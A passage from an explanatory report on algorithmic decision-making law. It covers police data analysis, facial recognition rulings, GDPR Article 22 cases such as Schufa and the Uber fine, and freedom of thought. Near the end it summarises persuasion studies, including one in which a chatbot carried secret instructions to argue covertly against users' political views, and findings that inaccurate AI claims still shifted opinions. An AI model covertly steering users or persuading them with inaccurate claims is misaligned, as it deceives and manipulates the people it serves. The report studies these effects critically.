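| Find only what officers could have found by hand, more slowly | Respect for the purposes for which the police hold the data |

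The Hesse law put almost no limits on data or methods, so it had to meet the conditions in the first row. But it let police analyse data as a precaution against future serious crimes, before any specific danger existed. About 12,000 of the 14,000 annual cases relied on that clause. The court let Hesse keep using it under much stricter conditions until the end of September 2023. Hamburg had copied the clause but never used it, and the court declared it void.

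The court also held that the legislature must set the basic limits on data and methods, and cannot leave them all to the police. The police may use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, because officials may lose the ability to check how the systems reach their results. This standard is looser than the EU Court's rule for air passengers, but that rule came from the wording of one directive.

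### How harmless data become sensitive

Hesse had defended its law partly by arguing that police would analyse only data they had lawfully obtained. Privacy law traditionally concentrates on collection. An authority needs a reason to collect data, and the principle of purpose limitation restricts how the data can be used later. The Constitutional Court observed that this principle dates from a time when people linked records themselves, and working hours limited what they could find out.

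Suppose one person in ten in a city practises a particular religion, and no office records who does. The parking office knows whose car stands near a place of worship every week, which is true of 40% of believers and 2% of everyone else. The schools know which parents keep their children at home on a certain holiday, which is true of 60% of believing families and 3% of others. Each fact is 20 times as common among believers. The odds that someone is a believer start at 1 to 9, and if both facts hold and are independent of each other, the odds become

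$$\frac{1}{9} \times 20 \times 20 \approx 44$$

or 44 to 1, a probability of about 98%. One fact alone gives only 69%. (The real figure would be lower if the families who do one thing also tend to do the other.) Both offices collected their data lawfully, and neither asked anyone about religion.

An experiment with real data gave similar results. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers to predict facts the volunteers had reported separately. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model relied on combinations of ordinary likes. If it were used to pick out gay men in a population where few men are gay, far fewer than 88% of its "gay" labels would be correct.

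People can ask an office to correct a wrong address, but a wrong inference is harder to correct because no clerk entered it and they may not know it exists.

In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data, which EU law protects more strictly. Protecting facts that can be inferred closes an obvious gap, but if every possible inference counted, almost any list of addresses would be sensitive. The German approach looks more workable for police platforms because it sets conditions on the analysis, where the sensitive fact first appears.

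### Live facial recognition in Cardiff and London

A live facial recognition camera turns each passing face into a set of measurements and compares it with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If there is no match, the software deletes the measurements at once. South Wales Police scanned around 500,000 faces this way in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, was within range of its cameras twice, once while shopping before Christmas and once at a protest against an arms fair.

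In August 2020 Bridges won his appeal on three of five grounds (Court of Appeal, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, 2020). The force's use of facial recognition cameras failed the first step of the Article 8 test. It was not "in accordance with the law" because the force's policies left individual officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also done an inadequate data protection assessment and breached its equality duty, as Tomlinson (2020) explains in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*.

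Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the judges should count the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, but they considered only the effect on him, found it negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people. This is hard to defend, because the police count the benefits to the whole public, including every arrest, and weighing those against the harm to one person favours the police. The German court does treat the number of people affected as a factor. It then treats the interference as less serious when the analysis takes seconds and has no consequences for people who do not match, which seems a fairer way to conclude that the interference is small.

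London's Metropolitan Police rewrote its facial recognition policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the new policy in court. Officers had stopped Thompson in February 2024 after the software matched him with a picture of his brother, and had threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Two High Court judges dismissed the claim in April 2026 (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026).

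The new policy allows cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, at events and sites that need protection, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It sets criteria for watchlists, and senior officers must authorise each use after weighing its effect on rights, including whether it may deter protest. The claimants said a reference to "operational experience" let officers choose almost any busy street. The judges read the phrase to mean the whole force's experience, which officers must apply alongside crime data.

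The claimants did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) criticises this narrow framing for leaving significant questions unanswered. A force that loses on the first step can fix the problem by writing a better policy, as the Met's case shows. But in both English cases, the court did not weigh the benefits of the scanning against the intrusion on everyone who walked past.

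The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in a year with 12 false alerts, or about one for every 250,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon and police made 173 arrests, or one for roughly every 2,700 people scanned. With so few false alerts, the main question is whether an arrest justifies scanning so many other people, and the answer probably depends on the offence.

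### The protester in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of him with the figure on Telegram, a messaging service. According to Glukhin, they used facial recognition to identify him from the pictures, collected footage from the stations he had passed through, and some days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. A court fined him for not giving notice of a demonstration.

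Russian law did not require police to record a facial recognition search or tell the person about it, so Glukhin could not easily prove that they had used the technology. The European Court of Human Rights (2023) inferred that they had, because the police had identified him very quickly, the government offered no other explanation and never explicitly denied using the technology, and public reports described many similar cases. The judgment is an important precedent for people who can show only the result of a hidden search.

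In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but decided the case on whether the facial recognition search was necessary. Glukhin had protested peacefully and alone, and the offence was minor, so the court found that the search met no "pressing social need". It called for detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, particularly for live facial recognition. Russia had left the Council of Europe the year before, so the judgment mattered mostly to other states.

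### How far courts accept the governments' case

Governments defend these systems by pointing to real harms, such as fraud and murder, and to criminals' own use of technology. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said that policing would fail if it could not keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Courts have rarely disputed the aim of preventing these harms.

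| System | Legal basis | Aim | Necessity and proportionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SyRI | Left open | Accepted | Failed: secret model, no independent review |
| EU air passenger records | Passed | Accepted | Passed, within limits the court set |
| Hesse police platform | Legislature had set too few limits | Accepted | Failed: too little needed to start a search |
| South Wales cameras | Failed: officers too free to choose | Accepted | Passed, as regards Bridges |
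| London cameras | Passed | Not in dispute | Not argued |
| Moscow metro | Doubted, left open | Accepted | Failed: minor offence, peaceful protest |

Governments also argue that disclosure helps people cheat. This is true of some indicators, since someone who knows that low water use looks suspicious can leave a tap running. It is much less true of official records such as property ownership, which a claimant can't easily alter. The risk of cheating is also no reason to hide the model from a judge or an independent auditor.

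Courts have hardly tested whether the systems work. The Hague judges did not ask for proof in advance, and the London judges excluded expert reports on effectiveness as irrelevant to whether the policy was lawful. Judges are right to be cautious about running police forces, but they can't say that a benefit outweighs an intrusion without some idea of how large the benefit is. A government that has run a system for years should have the figures.

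### Rules and rulings since 2025

The EU's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use first, except in emergencies. A search for a lone protester like Glukhin would be illegal. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy began using the technology that autumn.

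The Act is less strict about searching recorded images, which is apparently how the Moscow police first identified Glukhin. In Austria, police compared a photograph from a protest with more than 600,000 faces and investigated an innocent person. The data protection authority ruled this unlawful after a complaint by a digital rights group, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

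German states have kept buying data platforms. On the day of the Hesse ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised to write the ruling's limits into state law before introducing a similar system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria changed its police law in 2024, and in July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, which had supported the Hesse complaint, challenged the new law in the Constitutional Court. Baden-Württemberg's parliament authorised Palantir's software in November 2025, months after the state had signed the contract. Hesse had also bought its platform before passing a law to authorise it. Once the police have a system, the legislature has a financial reason to approve it.

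Britain still regulates facial recognition mainly through policies written by the bodies that use it. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament legislates, and in *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* it announced an appeal against the April ruling. In October 2026 Immigration Enforcement issued its own rules on watchlists and accuracy (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). By late November the Met was testing facial recognition on 100 officers' phones, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). The April judgment covered only the policy on live cameras, so it does not settle whether an officer may scan someone's face in the street with a phone.

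In the Kentucky case named in that bulletin's title, a detective arrested an innocent man solely because of a facial recognition match. The judge refused him qualified immunity, the defence that had protected the MiDAS supervisors in Michigan, so the detective can face a claim for damages.

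## Decisions taken without a human: the data protection rules

The Kentucky detective got into trouble because he relied on a match and nothing else. European data protection law has a general rule against that kind of reliance, and it binds companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. (Police work comes under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.)

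### From a French law to Article 22

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. No court could base a decision that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, so a French judge could not have relied on a score like the one the Wisconsin judge mentioned when sentencing Eric Loomis. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis for a decision. The law also gave people a right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing whose results were used against them.

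The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended the rule for officials and companies to every member state. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, feared that officials would give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective, and would stop taking responsibility. Its rule covered only programs that evaluated personal traits, such as creditworthiness or performance at work, and courts rarely applied it. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Schufa, the country's main credit bureau, could keep the weights in its scores secret. The court also treated the lender, not the bureau, as the decision-maker. Later EU rulings undermine both positions.

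The GDPR dropped the condition about personal traits and added a right to human intervention. It also introduced an exception to the rule for companies that obtain the person's explicit consent.

The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981 was the first binding international treaty on data protection. A 2018 protocol modernising it would protect a person from significant automated decisions taken "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Read literally, this is a right to a hearing more than a right to a human decision-maker, since a program could still decide if the person's views were taken into account. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

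### Article 22 element by element

Article 22 covers only a *decision* about a person. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. In the invented city that scores households for housing benefit, the program only sends a file to an investigator, so the city would argue that the investigator makes the decision.

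The decision must also be *solely* automated. Under guidelines agreed in 2018 by the EU's national data protection regulators, who now sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), human review counts only if the reviewer considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023 to the ride-hailing company Uber, which had dismissed drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. Uber said a team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The judges found this review little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the dismissals. Uber did not explain them adequately, and a court later ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

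The effect has to be legal or "similarly" significant. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan or a job has no legal effect in the narrow sense, because nobody has a right to either, but it can change a person's life as much. An algorithm's choice of which advertisement to show someone usually has neither kind of effect.

A solely automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. German law, for instance, lets tax offices issue fully automated assessments. Consent is a weak basis when the other side has the power. For example, a job applicant who must tick a box to apply has not chosen freely. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

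Most of the argument is about the word "necessary" in the contract exception. If a customer asks to pay by instalments on a shop's website at two in the morning, an employee could assess the request at nine, so on a strict reading a program is convenient but not necessary. The regulators roughly follow this reading in their guidelines, though they accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job may have no practical alternative to automated sifting.

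A company that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must include suitable safeguards. The GDPR also requires the company to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when it collects the data and when the person asks later.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

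A German lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after getting a poor score from Schufa. OQ asked Schufa what data it held and how it had calculated the score. Schufa disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and left the decisions to lenders.

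In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that a decision can include the result of a calculation. No human had taken part in this one, and the German court had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges also noted that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation. Schufa would not owe one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score had been calculated.

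The ruling also settled an older dispute. Some lawyers had read Article 22 as a right that a person must invoke, which would let companies automate decisions until somebody objected. The court called it a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

It is still unclear how strongly a lender must rely on the score before the score counts as a decision. For example, one lender might refuse everyone who scores below 60, while staff at another read those applicants' payslips and accept a third of them. Schufa does the same calculation for both, but it has taken a decision about the first lender's applicants and probably not about the second's. A bureau may not know how its clients use the score, and clients have a reason to describe it as one factor among many, as the Houston school district did with its teacher scores.

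The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If the invented city's investigator stops the benefit in nearly every case that the program flags, the flag may count as the decision. Regulators and courts have since used the article more often. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit indicators unlawful under the article in September 2025. It also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

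### What the bureau has to explain

The second ruling began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Vienna, CK, a contract that cost about €10 a month, because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances too weak. The Austrian authorities ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the check, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, decided that the bureau had already given enough information.

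In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the person must be told "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a bureau cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in such detail that nobody can follow it. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

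The court rejected an Austrian rule that normally barred access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A bureau that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This arrangement is better than the one in *Loomis*, where nobody outside the company checked the formula. The person still has to trust that the regulator can judge a scoring model, and the ruling does not guarantee that the person's own expert will see the model.

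### What a refused borrower can demand

Suppose a credit bureau starts everyone at 80 points, then subtracts 6 for each change of address in the last three years and 10 for an unpaid debt. A lender refuses anyone below 60. One applicant's file lists three moves and one unpaid debt, so she scores 80 − 18 − 10 = 52, and the lender's website turns her down.

If the bureau tells her only that the score "reflects your address history and payment behaviour", she cannot tell what to check. It would help her more to learn that without the debt she would have scored 62 and passed, while with one fewer move she would have scored 58 and still failed. She would then know to check the debt first. If it belongs to the previous tenant, correcting it would reverse the result, whereas correcting a misspelt address that the bureau had counted as a move would not.

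Here the lender draws strongly on the score, so she has claims against both companies:

| What she can demand | From whom | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation that a program decided, and a copy of her data | Lender and bureau | Free, normally within one month |
| An explanation of how her data led to the result | Mainly the bureau | No right to the code or full formula; trade secrets go to a regulator or court |
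| Correction of wrong records | Whoever holds them | She has to show the error |
| A human who reconsiders, and a chance to give her side | Whichever company took the automated decision | No right to the loan |
| A ruling that the decision was unlawful | Regulator or court | Succeeds if no exception applied |
| Compensation | Court | She must have suffered actual harm |

The fourth row can be awkward in practice because the bureau's staff can correct a score but can't lend money, while the lender's staff can approve the loan without knowing how the bureau calculated the score. She should therefore write to both.

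Most of these rights exist even when a person made the decision, but the fourth does not, so a lender could avoid it by having an employee properly review each file. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It lets borrowers ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit check involved automated processing, even if a person made the final decision.

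### The €825 million fine on Uber

Uber also received the largest fine so far under Article 22. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if ratings stayed low, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. It said Uber had since stopped the violations.

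The regulator's reasoning follows the elements of Article 22. The deactivations were solely automated because nobody at Uber took part in them, and they significantly affected drivers who could no longer work or earn through the platform, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains. The regulator found no human reviewer at all, so it did not need to decide, as the Amsterdam judges had, whether a reviewer had done enough. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first.

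Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software suspended drivers it had flagged for, among other things, taking detours to inflate fares. Uber said these suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person reviewed the permanent closures for low ratings, which the company's internal records should be able to settle.

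The company also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one reason for deactivation in one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The number of victims is also only one factor in setting a fine, and the GDPR caps such a fine at 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, less than half the maximum. Still, €825 million is a lot for a practice that ended years ago, and a court may reduce the fine.

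Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October 2026. The outcome is hard to predict. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled in court or were being contested by companies. The drivers get none of the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

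### Britain's replacement

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A company may now take a significant decision by machine alone if it has any ordinary legal ground for using the data. It no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the person explicitly consented. Restrictions similar to the old ones now apply only to decisions that use sensitive data.

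Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' test into the statute. But Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could remove a category of decisions from the safeguards without a new act.

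The British government argued that the old article was confusing and deterred companies from useful automation. Campaigners replied that people lose a protection that applied by default and keep only rights they have to exercise themselves. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data well enough for data to flow freely from the EU. The finding shows that the Commission accepts the British model, but it is weak evidence that people in Britain have lost nothing, because the Commission tests whether the system of protection as a whole is essentially equivalent to the EU's.

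### The dispute in Brussels

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing Article 22, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which companies may take one. The whole package is meant to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

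*Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban. That is true of the rule's wording, but the logical difference is small. A rule that allows fully automated decisions "only where" one of three conditions holds still forbids them in all other cases, and the three conditions were the familiar ones of contract, law and consent. The Commission also kept the right to human intervention.

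The more important change was to the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The shop that sells on credit at two in the morning could then use a program even though an employee could make the decision. Uber might have argued that suspending suspected fraudsters was necessary to its contracts with drivers, and PPC Land notes that the analysis would have been different under the new text. The company would still have owed drivers information and access to a human, so at least part of the case against it would probably have survived.

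The EU's data protection authorities objected to the recasting in their February 2026 opinion on the package. Member states resisted it too. Their first joint draft appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, which the campaign group EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a business submission published in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the member states' second draft was practically the same as the current law.

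That complaint may have been premature. The 21 May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) restored the words "shall have the right not to be subject to a decision". But its preamble still stated that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. A preamble is not binding on its own, but judges use it to interpret the articles, and this sentence bears directly on the meaning of "necessary". The member states may therefore have restored the old form of the rule while accepting much of the Commission's change to its substance.

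| Version | Starting point | Effect of having a human who could decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR since 2018 | Ban with three exceptions | Regulators doubt that automation is "necessary" |
| Britain since February 2026 | Allowed with safeguards | None, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| Commission proposal | Allowed under three conditions | None, under the article itself |
| Council draft of May 2026 | Ban with three exceptions | None, according to the preamble |

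The best argument for loosening the rule is that companies may avoid it in ways that leave customers worse off. A lender that openly automates its decisions has to provide information, access to a human on request and a way to contest the result. If it adds an employee who approves each refusal, it can claim that Article 22 no longer applies. The experiments on human review give little reason to think that a hurried employee would catch many errors, so the customer may get worse protection than from an openly automated system with a working complaints desk. Businesses also want certainty, and the German submission warned that even the Commission's version might leave regulators free to compare a program with a human process.

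However, a safeguard that people must ask for helps only those who ask. A survey that the Dutch regulator published in April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human to step in, according to PPC Land. In Michigan, most of the people whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud never appealed. A ban protects even people who never open the letter about a decision, provided that a regulator enforces it. Regulators can also act directly against token human review. In March 2025 the Dutch regulator consulted on guidance that would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the program and to use it when necessary.

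The second argument seems stronger where one automated mistake can take away someone's income, as it did for Uber's drivers. It is weaker for small purchases, where a refusal does little harm and few customers would want to wait until morning for an answer. Courts can already make this distinction by applying the requirement of a significant effect, and defining that requirement more clearly would address much of the businesses' complaint without changing the meaning of "necessary".

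Ambassadors of the member states had a draft negotiating position on their agenda for 26 June 2026, but the governments did not agree on one until 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Germany's reported objections concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the agreed changes on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, so the May draft remains the better guide to the governments' position on automated decisions.

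A joint draft report from two European Parliament committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can start only then. Until those negotiations finish, someone refused a loan in the EU can rely on Article 22 as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

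## Freedom of thought: inferring and steering what people think

Article 22 usually does not cover a platform's choice of which post or advertisement to show someone, because one choice rarely has a significant effect. But platforms make thousands of these choices for each user, partly by guessing what the user believes, fears or wants. Some lawyers argue that guessing people's thoughts and steering them can both breach freedom of thought, which Article 9 of the European Convention and Article 18 of the Covenant protect. Inner thought has absolute protection, so the dispute is nearly always about what counts as interference.

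### A right with hardly any case law

Courts have seldom had to decide what violates freedom of thought, usually because they could decide the case on another right. In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), Catalan police had handed members of a supposed sect to their families, who kept them in a hotel for ten days while specialists tried to talk them out of their beliefs. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to liberty and saw no need to consider Article 9, which protects freedom of thought.

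The UN Human Rights Committee came closer in a 2003 case from South Korea, where prisons pressed inmates to renounce communism. Yong-Joo Kang refused and spent thirteen years in solitary confinement. The Committee found a violation of the Covenant's articles on thought and expression, read together with its ban on discrimination.

Neither treaty defines "thought". Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the UN's first attempt to set out the right comprehensively in *Freedom of thought* (2021), a report to the General Assembly. He proposed that people must not be made to reveal their thoughts, be punished for them, or have them impermissibly altered. He also considered whether states must create good conditions for thinking, for instance through education, but found it unclear what this would require. Some of the people he consulted feared that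 governments would use such a duty to justify propaganda.

### Inferring what someone thinks

The protection against having to reveal one's thoughts is clearest when an official asks a direct question. In *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), the Strasbourg Court held that identity cards with a box for the holder's religion breached Article 9. Holders could leave the box blank, but the judges reasoned that doing so would set them apart.

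Software can infer what people think or feel without asking them. Emotion recognition systems measure a face, a voice or a pulse and label the person angry, nervous or deceitful. Other programs predict political views from photographs or online behaviour. People can refuse to answer a question, but they can't refuse when software infers the answer from their face or browsing history, which is a reason to treat inference as at least as serious as questioning. The counterargument is that people guess one another's thoughts from faces all the time. A border guard who notices that a traveller looks nervous does not violate Article 9, and it is not obvious why a camera that does the same would.

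Emotion recognition is also harder to assess because an emotion may not be a thought. The American legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, distinguishes thoughts with substantive content from emotions and preferences. Under that definition, the right to freedom of thought does not cover a program that detects anger, but it probably covers one that predicts a vote, because the Strasbourg Court has treated an intention to vote for a party as a thought.

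Emotion recognition software may also reveal very little. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl fewer than a third of the times they are angry. Shaheed cites a 2018 study in which some programs wrongly detected anger in black faces twice as often as in white ones. Software that is often wrong can still do great harm, but it is hard to say that it forces anyone to reveal their thoughts.

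Other rights may protect people in the worst cases. An Indian court once accepted a form of brain recording as evidence that a defendant had lied about memories of a murder, and imposed a life sentence. In 2010 India's Supreme Court, relying mainly on the rule against self-incrimination, ruled that investigators could not force such tests on anyone.

### Punishing a predicted view

The ban on punishing thoughts fits software better, because on Shaheed's reading a punishment can violate the right whether or not the authorities identified the thought correctly. Accuracy is therefore no defence, though under Article 8 it helps a state argue that a program is proportionate. Suppose the invented city stops a claimant's housing benefit because its new module has labelled him an extremist. The city could not defend the decision by showing that the module is right nine times out of ten.

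Shaheed reports that the Chinese authorities analyse biometric and other personal data to find people with "extremist" or "unhealthy" thoughts before they act on them. Some employers already monitor workers' brain activity, and scholars fear that employers could penalise workers for thinking about joining a union.

Governments can reply that they respond to conduct, not beliefs. Several states, for example, have made it a crime to open online material that could help a terrorist. But if a historian and a sympathiser open the same manual, and the police act only against the person a program predicts to be a sympathiser, the difference in treatment depends on a prediction about belief. Criminal law also considers people's intent, as when it distinguishes murder from manslaughter, but normally only after someone has done something harmful.

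### From persuasion to manipulation

Shaheed describes three ways of altering thoughts that may be impermissible: coercion through force or threats, direct changes to the brain (for instance with drugs), and manipulation. Algorithmic systems mostly raise the question of manipulation. The Council of Europe Committee of Ministers' *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) warned of a growing threat to people's right to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems. It said that machine learning tools could influence emotions and thoughts, "sometimes subliminally", and that personalised persuasion might weaken democracy.

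The ministers asked governments to hold public debates about where acceptable persuasion ends. They suggested that influence might be unacceptable if it is subliminal, exploits a person's vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or undermines independent decision-making. They also wanted states to consider safeguards beyond data protection and privacy, and to guard against "political redlining", in which campaigns address only the voters they are most likely to sway.

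The declaration does not bind states or mention Article 9. The Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation does name freedom of thought, and it also warns of "highly personalised manipulation".

Shaheed offered judges four questions for telling manipulation from persuasion. Did the person freely consent to the practice? Would a reasonable person notice the attempt to influence them? Does the influencing party have much more power than the person, and use it to promote one narrative and exclude others? Does the practice do harm? Commentators disagree about whether harm is necessary for manipulation or only makes it worse. Shaheed meant the list as a starting point and expected each question's weight to vary by case, for example when children are involved.

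### How far chatbots change minds

The ministers admitted in 2019 that the effects of algorithmic persuasion were "underexplored". Since then, researchers have measured several of them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was an AI model or a human. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the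 fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7p over the control group, and an AI model raised them by about 21p.

The AI models' advantage in changing opinions seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims moved opinions further, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had given them false information. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

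Personalisation, which worried the ministers most, may matter less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but another that found only small effects from tailoring and attributed more influence to the facts in the messages.

These experiments involve people who have agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to an assistant built to resemble ChatGPT. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came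 up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in a survey.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader scale of three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), which was just statistically significant and would move a person in the middle of the range to about the 51st percentile. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to about the 64th percentile.

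This was partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention of basic income. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received at least one covert argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07. This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Some users also noticed, as the covert group rated the assistant slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

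A determined company could achieve more than this experiment did. It covered one issue and used mild instructions and a model that the researchers had not trained to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Velez and colleagues accept that small effects could matter in a close election, where one voter in a hundred changing sides shifts the margin by two points.

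### Reordering the feed

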